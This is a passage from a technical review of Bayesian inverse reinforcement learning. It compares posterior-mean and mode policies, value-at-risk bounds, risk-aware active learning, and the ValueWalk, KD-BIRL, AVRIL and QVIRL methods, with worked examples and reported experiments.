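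Their second test was a car race with 3,150 states and five reward weights. The demonstrator had a weight of 1 on reaching a goal and 0.1 on driving fast. The mean estimated the weight on speed as 0.32 and the mode as 0.29, both about three times too high. The demonstrator reached a goal in 20 steps on average, the mode's policy in 25 and the mean's policy in 33, because the last spent longer driving fast around the track. Such similar weights gave quite different behaviour, so the test mainly shows how sensitive this task is to small errors. For a second demonstrator, who preferred to drive slowly, both estimates led to the right policy.

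### Expected loss and agreement with the demonstrations

The theorem is compatible with the objection because it identifies the policy with the lowest expected loss, whereas the objection concerns whether a policy agrees with the demonstrations.

Suppose the observed action is better than its alternative by 0.2 under one reward and worse by 1 under another. The task ends after one choice, α is 1, and the rewards are equally likely at first. After seeing the choice, the observer gives the first reward a probability of 0.67. Copying the demonstrator is therefore optimal under the posterior mode, and it is probably right. But copying has an expected loss of 0.33 × 1 = 0.33, while the alternative has an expected loss of 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13. The alternative is optimal under the mean reward because copying, when wrong, loses five times as much as the alternative does when wrong. If the observer knows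 that the demonstrator never errs, it should change the likelihood, and then copying would be optimal under the mean reward too.

The mode also depends on how the observer writes the reward, a weakness Choi and Kim don't discuss. Suppose an unknown reward r is positive and has posterior density e^(−r), which is highest at r = 0. If the observer describes the same beliefs in terms of θ = log r, the change of variables multiplies the density by r. The density of θ is then r e^(−r), which is highest at r = 1. The mean of r is 1 in both cases. Multiplying all rewards by a constant or adding a constant to them does no harm, but a nonlinear change of variables can alter the mode and so the recommended policy.

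Neither the posterior mean nor the mode resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping. In the L and R example with unlimited demonstrations and a Gaussian prior, the mean and mode are the same reward, which divides the switching cost wrongly between the states. With a uniform prior, every reward that the prior allows and that fits the behaviour is a mode, so the result of a gradient search depends on where it starts.

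### Bounding the loss of a policy

A user may also want to know how bad the chosen policy could be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a measure from finance called value at risk. The 95% value at risk of a policy is the loss that it stays within with probability 0.95, here over the posterior. The calculation works for any policy:

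1. Draw rewards from the posterior by MCMC.
2. For each one, compute the policy's loss compared with the optimal policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and read off a value slightly above the 95th percentile, to allow for having only a limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence in the estimate, the bound is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This margin is correct for independent samples, but MCMC samples are correlated, so the observer has to discard many of them or widen the margin.

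In the L and R example, under the posterior from unlimited demonstrations at γ = 0.5, switching from L at γ = 0 has a 95% value at risk of about 0.74. The true loss is 0.4. The bound therefore indicates a risk of loss that can't be seen from the mean reward or the mode.

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids. The 95% bound averaged 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire gave 142.59 and 47.53, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. With Brown and Niekum's reward scaling, no policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so both of the older bound's values were uninformative. However, the older bound doesn't depend on a prior, while the new one is only as reliable as its prior and likelihood. When demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time and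 the observer assumed a rationality coefficient of 50, the new bound often fell below the true loss. Coefficients between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds.

In a driving simulator, bounds computed from a single demonstration of safe driving were used to rank three policies. The bounds were 0.85 for a policy that drove safely, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound that compared only how often each feature occurred ranked the safe policy last.

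Losses have no natural scale, because doubling a reward doubles every loss. Brown and Niekum therefore scaled the reward weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. This works less well when every state-action pair has its own weight. In the L and R example, the absolute values of the true reward sum to 2, while those of the shaped reward (0, −1.4, 2, 2.6) sum to 6. Any policy has the same loss under both rewards before scaling, but afterwards its loss under the shaped reward is a third of its loss under the true reward.

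### Asking for help where the risk is highest

Brown, Cui and Niekum used these bounds in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to decide which demonstrations to request. The robot finds the best policy for the most probable reward and computes the value at risk of that policy's loss from each starting state. It asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the value at risk is below a chosen threshold for every starting state. In another version, the robot shows what it would do from the riskiest state, and a person marks the good and bad parts.

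With an earlier method, the robot asked about the states where the demonstrator's action was hardest to predict, but the answers may not improve its policy. In one grid, the robot couldn't avoid a blue cell from any of the rightmost states, so learning more about blue there would not have improved its policy. The earlier method still had the robot ask about a state beside a blue cell, while the risk-aware method had it ask about yellow.

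On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, risk-aware questions reduced the loss faster than the earlier method or random questions. When a person marked good and bad behaviour, the risk-aware method learned less per question than one that maximised information about the reward, but it chose each question in 0.01 seconds rather than 866 seconds. Its advantage over random questions was small on these grids. On a grid with a barrier, where few states were informative, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-aware questions to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. The risk-aware method also beat random questions in simulated tests of teaching a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table.

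### What replaced these methods

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, improved the stopping rule by dividing the loss by the difference in value between the optimal policy and a random one. Scaling the reward doesn't change this ratio, and neither does potential shaping, which shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. The 2019 paper had suggested dividing by the optimal value alone, but shaping can change that ratio. In the first two-state MDP, a loss of 0.5 from state 1 is 50% of the optimal value, but only 2.4% after adding 10 to both rewards.

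In a study with 11 people, Trinh and colleagues' robot stopped asking for demonstrations after receiving them in 22% of the states of a grid and 25% of the states in a driving task. Stopping only when the policy no longer changed required demonstrations in 45% and 69% of the states. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations, choosing the questions by value at risk reduced the share of states needed by about 13%.

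For choosing a policy, Brown and colleagues replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst cases. Value at risk ignores how bad those cases are, and finding the policy that optimises it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Conditional value at risk avoids both problems. For returns X and the worst 5% of cases, it equals

max_z { z − E[max(0, z − X)] / 0.05 }

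The return under each sampled reward is linear in the visit counts u(s,a), so linear programming can find the best counts. Brown and colleagues maximise λ times the expected return plus (1 − λ) times the conditional value at risk. Setting λ to 1 gives the optimal policy for the mean reward, and lower values give more cautious policies.

The test problem was a factory machine that ages through four states. Leaving the machine alone costs little on average but may cost a lot, especially when it is old. The policy for the mean reward never repaired it. The most cautious policy sometimes repaired it in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Randomising can reduce risk because the policy then doesn't rely entirely on one reward being correct. In the earlier one-choice example, copying the demonstrator one time in six has an expected loss of 0.17 under either reward, while always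 taking the alternative risks a loss of 0.2.

With state-action rewards, it matters whether the agent is cautious about its return or its loss. Because of shaping, the worst cases for return may just be rewards with a low value of c in the starting state. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes this effect, and Brown and colleagues offer that as an option. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends their method to continuous states and unknown transitions.

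The rule for choosing questions has a flaw too. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows it with a two-state example. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The robot doesn't know which action is which in either state. When γ is above 0.8, the value at risk is highest in the first state, because a robot that starts there could choose wrongly in both states, so the robot asks about the first state. With γ = 0.9 and equally likely starting states, the expected loss after that answer would be 9.5, compared with 1 if the robot had asked about the second state.

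Their own rule chooses the question expected to give the most information about where the robot's policy is wrong. On 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss within 50 questions, while the value-at-risk rule lagged. On 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well. Bajgar and colleagues still used the value-at-risk rule in 2026 to choose demonstrations for a simulated lunar lander.

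## ValueWalk: sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Value at risk and the rules for choosing questions both need many samples from the posterior. PolicyWalk produces them by proposing a reward and then finding its optimal policy. ValueWalk, introduced by Bajgar and colleagues in 2024, proposes the optimal Q-values first and then computes the reward they imply, which takes no planning.

### From Q-values back to rewards

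Rearranging the definition of Q* gives

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[max_a' Q*(s',a')|s,a]

An observer who has Q* can compute the right-hand side directly, so one pass through the state-action pairs gives the whole reward function. Computing Q* from the reward requires solving the Bellman equation, usually by iteration, and each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of 100 can take about 460 passes.

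Each table of Q-values matches exactly one state-action reward. The formula turns any table Q into a reward for which Q satisfies the Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so Q must be that reward's Q*. A sampler can therefore move through tables of Q-values without missing any reward or counting one twice.

In the example with states L and R, the true Q-values are (0.3, 0.6, 2, 0.9), in the order L stay, L switch, R stay, R switch. The best values are 0.6 in L and 2 in R. Since γ is 0.5, subtracting half the next state's best value from each Q-value gives the true reward, (0, −0.4, 1, 0.6).

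Adding 2 to both Q-values in R, a case of potential shaping, gives (0.3, 0.6, 4, 2.9). The formula turns these into (0, −1.4, 2, 2.6), the shaped reward from the earlier example. ValueWalk makes sampling faster but does not reduce that ambiguity.

*Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes* (2012) sampled values before ValueWalk did. It inferred the optimal value function of a human controller with a Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC that updates groups of unknowns in turn. Its goal was to learn the demonstrator's policy, whereas ValueWalk uses the values to get a posterior over rewards.

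### The algorithm

For finitely many states and actions and known transitions, a step of ValueWalk goes as follows.

1. Propose a new table of Q-values, Q.
2. Find the best action in each state under Q. Build a matrix P whose entry for (s,a) and (s',a') is T(s'|s,a) if a' is the best action in s', and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute the reward R = (I − γP)Q.
4. Evaluate the prior density at R and multiply it by the determinant of I − γP.
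5. Evaluate the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations at Q.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5, and use the product to accept or reject Q and R together.

Suppose the sampler is at the true Q-values in the L and R example. Each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, α is 1, and the observer has seen one switch from L and one stay in R. The sampler proposes raising Q(R, stay) from 2 to 2.2.

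The new reward is (0, −0.5, 1.1, 0.6). Two rewards have changed, because a higher value in R also changes the inferred reward for switching there from L. The prior density falls by a factor of 0.861. The gap in R rises from 1.1 to 1.3, which raises the likelihood by a factor of 1.047. The best actions haven't changed, so the determinant hasn't either. A simple accept-or-reject sampler would accept with probability 0.861 × 1.047, or 0.90.

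Bajgar and colleagues prove that this procedure samples rewards correctly. If the walk through Q-values satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the long run it moves from one point to another as often as it moves back, then the accompanying walk through rewards does too. If the walk can also reach every part of the space, the rewards it visits will eventually follow the posterior.

### What the determinant does

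The observer states the prior in terms of rewards, but the sampler moves through Q-values, and changing variables changes a probability density. With a single state, a single action and γ = 0.5, Q = R/(1 − γ) = 2R. If R is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1. Q is then uniform between 0 and 2, so its density is 0.5, which is R's density times 1 − γ. With many state-action pairs, the determinant replaces 1 − γ as the factor by which the map from Q-values to rewards changes volumes.

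In the L and R example, the determinant is 0.5 when the best policy is to switch from L and stay in R, 0.25 when staying is best in both states, and 0.75 when switching is best in both. It changes only when a best action changes, so a program can store it between steps.

Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. That is plausible when the demonstrations clearly show which actions are best, because the determinant is then nearly always the same. Otherwise, omitting it effectively changes the prior. In the example, the odds of "always stay" being optimal rather than "always switch" would be three times as high as the observer intended. With ten separate copies of the same problem, the factor would be 3^10, or about 59,000.

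The matrix I − γP has a row for every state-action pair, but its determinant equals that of I − γT^π, which has only one row per state. This follows from the identity det(I − AB) = det(I − BA). With four actions, computing the smaller determinant takes about a sixty-fourth of the time by standard methods.

### Using the slope of the posterior

PolicyWalk originally made each proposal by changing one reward by a fixed amount in a random direction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes better proposals by using the slope of the log-posterior. It treats the current point as a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior is high, gives the ball a random push, and follows its path for many small steps. The end of the path can be far from the start and still be probable, so the sampler usually accepts it. Bajgar and colleagues use a version that stops when the path begins to turn back on itself.

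The slope of the log-posterior is easy to compute in ValueWalk. In the example above, raising Q(R, stay) increases the log-likelihood of the observed stay at a rate of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and decreases the log-prior at a rate of 0.7. The log-posterior therefore falls at a net rate of 0.45, so following the slope uphill lowers this Q-value.

The maximum in the Bellman equation has a kink wherever the best action changes, so Bajgar and colleagues smooth it by averaging over the next actions with softmax weights. This introduces a small error. With a sharpness of 10, the value of L in the example comes out as 0.586 instead of 0.6, and the reward for staying there as 0.007 instead of 0. Their determinant treats the softmax weights as constants, although they change with Q, so it is exact for the true maximum but only approximate for the smoothed one.

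PolicyWalk can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. As long as the optimal policy stays the same, Q* is linear in the reward, so its gradient is easy to compute. But a single trajectory contains many small steps, and the sampler may have to update the optimal policy at each one.

### Matching the values to the reward

ValueWalk needs as many values as there are unknown rewards. Bajgar and colleagues therefore say that the sampler should use state values V(s) when the reward depends only on the state, and values W(s,a,s') when it depends on the state, action and next state. In the table, N is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and W(s,a,s') is the return from taking action a in state s and moving to s'.

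| Reward | Unknowns | Values to sample | Reward computed from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | N | V(s) | V(s) − γ max_a E_a[V(s')] |
| R(s,a) | Nk | Q(s,a) | Q(s,a) − γE_a[max_a' Q(s',a')] |
| R(s,a,s') | N²k | W(s,a,s') | W(s,a,s') − γV(s'), with V(s) = max_a E_a[W(s,a,s')] |

For the first two-state MDP, with V(1) = 1, V(2) = 2 and γ = 0.5, the first formula gives the correct rewards, R(1) = 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 and R(2) = 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The sampler then computes the Q-values for the likelihood as R(s) + γE_a[V(s')].

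Suppose an observer ignores this advice and samples four free Q-values in the L and R example, with a prior that allows only state rewards. The formula for R(s,a) has to give the same number for both actions in each state. For L, this requires

Q(L, stay) − 0.5V(L) = Q(L, switch) − 0.5V(R)

and R has a similar equation. A random proposal satisfies these equations with probability zero, so the sampler would reject everything.

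Computing a single reward per state from V(s) = max_a Q(s,a) doesn't solve the problem, because the prior then places no limit on the Q-values of the worse actions. If the demonstrator never takes a particular action in some state, that action's Q-value can fall indefinitely without making the demonstrations any less likely. The posterior therefore has an infinite integral, and the sampler drifts towards Q-values under which the demonstrator would never take that action.

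A third option is a state-action prior in which the rewards of different actions in a state are almost perfectly correlated. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) say this works in theory but can cause numerical problems. With two actions and a correlation of 0.9999, the prior is 141 times as wide in one direction as in the other. A Hamiltonian sampler has to take steps small enough for the narrow direction, so it crosses the wide one slowly.

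The same mismatch arises for any reward with fewer unknowns than the table of Q-values has entries. If the reward is a weighted sum of three features, most tables of Q-values don't correspond to any permitted reward. This may be why Bajgar and colleagues, in their 2025 work on active learning, kept PolicyWalk for the environment whose rewards had more structure.

Sometimes a different set of values restores the match. With additive action costs, R(s,a) = r(s) − κ(a), the sampler can propose the state values V together with the costs κ, and compute

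r(s) = V(s) − max_a (γE_a[V(s')] − κ(a))

With 100 states, four actions and one cost set to zero, this gives 103 values for 103 unknowns. In the L and R example, V = (0.6, 2) and a switching cost of 0.4 give the correct rewards, r(L) = 0 and r(R) = 1. The determinant is again that of I − γT^π.

### The gridworld tests

Bajgar and colleagues first tested ValueWalk on a 3 × 3 grid. The demonstrator starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, which has a reward of 10 and ends the run. An obstacle between the two corners has a reward of −30, and every other square has a reward of −1. The observer sees 50 steps. Its prior treats the squares' rewards as independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

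ValueWalk and PolicyWalk should sample the same posterior, and they appeared to do so. Bajgar and colleagues compared their samples for each of the nine rewards using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. None of the differences was significant, with every p-value above 0.2. Because the test compares one reward at a time, it could miss a difference in how the rewards are correlated.

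In their 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues also checked ValueWalk's uncertainty estimates on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, drawing the rewards from a known prior and giving ValueWalk the correct rationality coefficient. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 89% of states.

On the 3 × 3 grid, the posterior was centred near the true reward for most squares, but not for the goal, because the demonstrations were compatible with a mildly negative reward there. A demonstrator may head for the goal to collect a positive reward or to escape negative rewards elsewhere. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every ordinary step has a reward of −1. Wandering forever has a value of −10. Stepping from a neighbouring square into a goal with a reward of −5 has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5, which is better. In the samples, the goal's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too.

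Adding a constant to every reward would therefore change behaviour on this grid, although it didn't in the earlier examples. An agent that ends the run gives up the constant on every later step, so a large enough constant would make it avoid the goal.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the samplers' speeds by measuring how many seconds each took per effective sample, where the number of effective samples accounts for the correlation between successive samples.

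| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid, which has 144 states, would take PolicyWalk 68 hours, its Hamiltonian version about five hours, and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Hamiltonian proposals make PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards gives a further factor of 24.

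ValueWalk's running time hardly rises between 36 and 144 states, although the larger grid requires much more arithmetic. Fixed software overhead probably accounts for much of the time on these small grids, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting running times on grids with thousands of states.

The comparison also covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. The paper presents ValueWalk in terms of Q-values, but in these tests it sampled one value per state, while PolicyWalk sampled one reward per state. With four actions, a state-action reward on the largest grid would have 576 unknowns instead of 144. ValueWalk would still avoid planning, but these times don't show how much faster than PolicyWalk it would be.

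### Continuous states and unknown transitions

With continuous states, an observer can't store a Q-value for each one, so Bajgar and colleagues represent Q with a small neural network and sample its parameters. For each proposed set of parameters, they compute the implied rewards at a chosen set of state-action pairs and evaluate a Gaussian-process prior on those rewards. The likelihood still comes from the Q-values at the demonstrated states.

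The reward at each pair depends on the expected value of the next state, which they approximate by averaging over sampled next states. If the observer has only recorded trajectories, the average contains just the one next state that occurred, and this is exact only when transitions are deterministic. (One printed version of the algorithm omits γ from the line that computes the reward, though the equation in the text includes it.)

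The continuous version has no determinant, and the number of network parameters need not equal the number of rewards in the prior, so the proof for the finite case doesn't apply. The walk is still more likely to sample networks that fit the demonstrations and imply plausible rewards, but the effective prior also depends on the network's design and on where the observer evaluates the reward.

If the transition probabilities in a finite problem are unknown, the observer can estimate them from the observed transition frequencies and apply the reward prior only to the state-action pairs in the data. The fuller Bayesian approach samples the transition probabilities along with Q. This requires a prior on the transition probabilities, and the likelihood must include the probabilities of the observed transitions because they no longer cancel.

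### Tests on control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues tried the continuous version on three standard simulations: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). The observer had 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstration trajectories and no access to the simulator. The resulting agent chose the action with the highest median Q-value across the posterior samples.

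The main competitor was AVRIL, a faster method that uses variational inference and learns a single estimate of the Q-values. With 15 trajectories, both methods came close to the demonstrator's performance, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. With more data, ValueWalk's predictions of the demonstrator's actions in 100 other trajectories also became more accurate and more confident, while AVRIL's did not do so consistently. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that ValueWalk does better with little data because it tracks uncertainty in the Q-values.

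These tests measure imitation. The agent acts directly on the sampled Q-values in the environment the demonstrations came from, so the results don't show whether the inferred rewards would be useful elsewhere.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train, mostly on a graphics processor, while AVRIL took between one and five minutes. Bajgar and colleagues accept the longer training time, arguing that a sampler that gets close to the true posterior is useful as a standard for checking faster methods. They used ValueWalk this way in 2026. Once trained, the agent needs less than a millisecond to choose an action.

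### Other ways to reduce planning

An earlier approach kept PolicyWalk's planning and tried to reduce the number of steps. In *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, Michini and How (2012) report much faster convergence with no loss in solution quality. Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), describes the method in detail.

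Michini's example is a 15 × 15 grid divided into five rooms, some of which the demonstrator never visits. PolicyWalk spends much of its time changing rewards in the unvisited rooms, although the demonstrations contain almost no information about them. The modified sampler gives each state a relevance score between 0 and 1, which is higher for states similar to those the demonstrator visited. It picks a state at random, keeps it with probability equal to its score, and otherwise picks again. Most proposals therefore change rewards that the demonstrations provide information about.

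Michini treats the wandering of rewards in unvisited states as wasted effort, which is right if the goal is a good policy near the demonstrations. But if the demonstrations contain no information about a reward, its posterior is the same as its prior, and a correct sampler should explore all of it. The modified sampler starts every reward at its most probable value under the prior, and in a short run the rewards of irrelevant states will hardly move. These rewards will look certain even though they are the least certain, which is dangerous if the observer then computes value at risk.

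The second change is a cooling schedule, which raises the acceptance ratio to the power 1/τ and gradually lowers τ. If a proposal is half as probable as the current reward, the walk accepts it with probability 0.5 at τ = 1, 0.25 at τ = 0.5 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1. The walk settles on a peak of the posterior sooner, but its samples no longer represent the posterior's width.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid planning altogether by learning from other tasks. They assume that the observer has demonstrations from several training tasks whose rewards it already knows. In medicine, for example, a doctor's notes might state the goal of each treatment. To find the likelihood of an action under a candidate reward R, they use a kernel density estimate:

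P(s,a|R) ≈ Σ_j K_j(s,a) K'_j(R) / Σ_j K'_j(R)

The sums run over the training observations. K_j(s,a) is large when the state and action resemble those in observation j, and K'_j(R) is large when R is close to the reward behind that observation. The estimate averages the behaviour in the training tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose rewards resemble R. It needs neither Q* nor the Boltzmann assumption, but it assumes that demonstrators in the new task respond to rewards in the same way as demonstrators in the training tasks.

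Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards that produce the demonstrator's behaviour as the data from both the training tasks and the new task grow without limit. The training rewards have to cover the space of possible rewards, which is hard when there are many unknowns. With their Gaussian kernel, the observer can learn about at most m − 1 directions in the space of rewards from m training rewards, however many demonstrations there are.

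The first experiment by Mandyam and colleagues, on a 2 × 2 grid, shows the difficulty. The true reward was 1 in the fourth state and 0 elsewhere. One training reward was 1 in the first state, and the other was 1 in the second. The estimated likelihood then depends only on the difference between the candidate's rewards in the first two states, so it contains no information about the fourth. Yet they report a posterior concentrated around the true reward, which the training data, as described, can't explain.

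On a 5 × 5 grid with three training rewards, the posterior mean led to the correct corner but was wrong in several other states. Mandyam and colleagues then switched to rewards with few unknowns. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 measurements of the patient and the chosen treatment into three features, and used four training rewards to infer three weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations from the new task, their method lost less value than AVRIL. Four training rewards can provide information about three directions, so this experiment had enough training rewards to identify every weight, unlike the experiments on the small grids.

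## AVRIL and QVIRL: approximate posteriors for larger problems

ValueWalk took hours on control tasks, even with networks of at most 48 hidden units. Variational inference is much faster, but it fits a distribution over rewards, while the likelihood depends on Q*. A direct approach would solve the MDP for every sampled reward and differentiate through the solution. AVRIL and QVIRL avoid this in different ways, and their uncertainty estimates differ greatly as a result.

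### AVRIL: two networks and a penalty

In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced the first variational method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). They designed it with hospitals in mind, where a program can study treatment records but can't experiment on patients, so AVRIL needs only recorded trajectories and no model of the transitions.

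One network takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for the reward there. These define a Gaussian distribution q. A second network returns a single estimate of the Q-value of each action. Suppose the demonstrator took action a in state s, reached s' and then took action a'. For each such step, training tries to maximise

log P(a|s) − KL(q‖prior) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a'))

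P(a|s) is the Boltzmann probability that follows from the Q-values. The KL term keeps each reward distribution close to the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The last term connects the two networks. By the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a') is the reward that the Q-values imply for this step, and the term is large when that reward has high density under q. Without it, the second network would learn to copy the demonstrator, and the first would return the prior.

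The formula uses the demonstrator's next action, even when that action is a mistake. In the example with states L and R, the true values of Q* are (0.3, 0.6, 2, 0.9). If the demonstrator switches from L and then stays in R, the formula gives the correct reward for switching, 0.6 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.4. If the demonstrator instead leaves R by mistake, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.15 for the same switch. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this bias by defining Q as the value of continuing with the demonstrator's own policy, including its mistakes. Their demonstrator therefore differs slightly from one that chooses by Q*.

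In its main test, AVRIL predicted from intensive-care records whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator that day, and in a harder version whether they would also give antibiotics. It was the most accurate of the methods compared. The inferred reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. A new policy trained on the inferred rewards did almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. However, nobody knows the doctors' true rewards, so we can't use these records to check whether the reward distributions are accurate.

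Chan and van der Schaar allow both state-only and state-action rewards. They argue that a state-only reward forces the Q-network to account for the environment's dynamics, while a state-action reward captures some of that information itself. This can make the policy worse but the reward easier to interpret. The difference follows from the Bellman equation, which gives every table of Q-values a matching state-action reward. With state-action rewards, the link between the networks therefore excludes no table, and only the prior favours one over another, whereas requiring a state-only reward rules out most tables.

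### Why a single Q makes the posterior too narrow

Each table of Q-values matches exactly one reward, so uncertainty about the reward should come with uncertainty about Q. But AVRIL has only one estimate of Q. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call it "theoretically suspect" to fit one Q-function alongside a distribution over rewards.

If q satisfied the Bellman equation exactly, it would put all its probability on one reward. Any remaining width depends on how loosely λ enforces the equation. Suppose the implied reward for a step equals the prior mean, and the prior variance is τ². The part of the objective that depends on σ² is then

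½(1 − λ) log σ² − σ²/(2τ²)

This is largest at σ² = (1 − λ)τ². With λ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 71% of the prior's, and with λ = 0.9 it is 32%. When λ is 1 or more, the best variance is zero. q can be somewhat wider when the implied reward is far from the prior mean, but the number of demonstrations doesn't enter the calculation. Adding a second copy of every demonstration would double the objective and leave its maximum in the same place. Under Bayes' rule, the copies would count as new evidence and narrow the posterior.

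In the L and R example, with unlimited demonstrations and independent priors of standard deviation 1, the true posterior standard deviation is 0.55 for each staying reward and 0.84 for each switching reward. The rewards also vary together, so the standard deviation of the switching cost in L is only 0.45. AVRIL treats the rewards as independent. If it covered all four state-action pairs with λ = 0.5, it would give each reward a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 and the switching cost about 1. With λ = 1, it would treat the switching cost as certain. No value of λ gives the right standard deviation for every quantity.

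### Comparing AVRIL with the true posterior

Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with ValueWalk on the 3 × 3 grid described earlier. Some of AVRIL's reward distributions were much too narrow, and the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely improbable under them.

AVRIL also failed to learn that the obstacle was bad. The demonstrator always walked around it, and AVRIL updates only the rewards of states that appear in the demonstrations, so the obstacle's inferred reward was no lower than that of most other squares. An observer who knows the transitions can infer from the detour that the obstacle is bad, and nearly all of ValueWalk's samples gave it a lower reward than the two squares below it. Bajgar and colleagues corrected AVRIL's error with a version that uses the known transitions and applies the objective in every state.

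That version is still very sensitive to λ. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested it on another 3 × 3 grid, with a prior standard deviation of 66. At λ = 0.2, the posterior standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states, and at λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior.

The formula for σ² would explain this abrupt change if the program counted the KL term once per state and the Bellman term once for each of the five actions. The factor 1 − λ would then become 1 − 5λ, which is zero at λ = 0.2.

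### AVRIL in language models

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, applied AVRIL to example answers for a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward after every token has the same prior. Because the text records all earlier choices, rewarding the choice of a token also rewards reaching a new state, so it matters little here whether rewards depend on states or on state-action pairs. On one dataset of helpful answers, a version that also learned from rejected answers ranked the preferred answer higher in 74.8% of pairs, compared with 72.4% for the best alternative. Cai and Yuan (2026), in *X-KD*, used the same states, actions and kind of prior to train small language models to imitate a larger one. With the smallest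 model, their best version scored 13.81 on a summarisation measure, against 13.69 for the best alternative, but solved fewer school mathematics problems, 12.35% against 12.50%. These tests measure the models' performance, not the accuracy of the reward distributions, and Cai and Yuan report that the results are sensitive to λ.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q*

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the single estimate of Q with a joint Gaussian distribution over the optimal Q-values. Like ValueWalk, it computes rewards from Q-values, so it never has to solve the MDP.

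With finitely many states, QVIRL can store the means and covariances of the Q-values. In continuous environments, it uses a neural network that takes a state-action pair and returns the mean and standard deviation of its Q-value, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. The correlation between two Q-values depends on how close their embeddings are.

The L and R example shows why the correlations matter. With unlimited demonstrations and independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1 on the rewards, each Q-value has a posterior standard deviation of 1.10. The two Q-values in a state are perfectly correlated, because the demonstrations fix the gap between them but not their level. The Q-values in L have a correlation of 0.67 with those in R. An observer who kept the standard deviations but ignored the correlations would calculate a standard deviation of 1.22 for the reward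 for staying in L, which is higher than both the prior value of 1 and the correct posterior value of 0.55.

### The maximum of several Gaussians

To find the distribution of a reward, QVIRL needs the distribution of the next state's value, V*(s') = max_a Q*(s',a). The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation that Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian variables X and Y with means m_X and m_Y, let ω be the standard deviation of X − Y, and let ν = (m_X − m_Y)/ω. Then

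E[max(X,Y)] = m_X Φ(ν) + m_Y Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν)

E[max(X,Y)²] = (m_X² + σ_X²) Φ(ν) + (m_Y² + σ_Y²) Φ(−ν) + (m_X + m_Y) ω φ(ν)

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The two formulas are exact. The approximation comes from replacing the maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. With more than two actions, the program includes them in the maximum one at a time.

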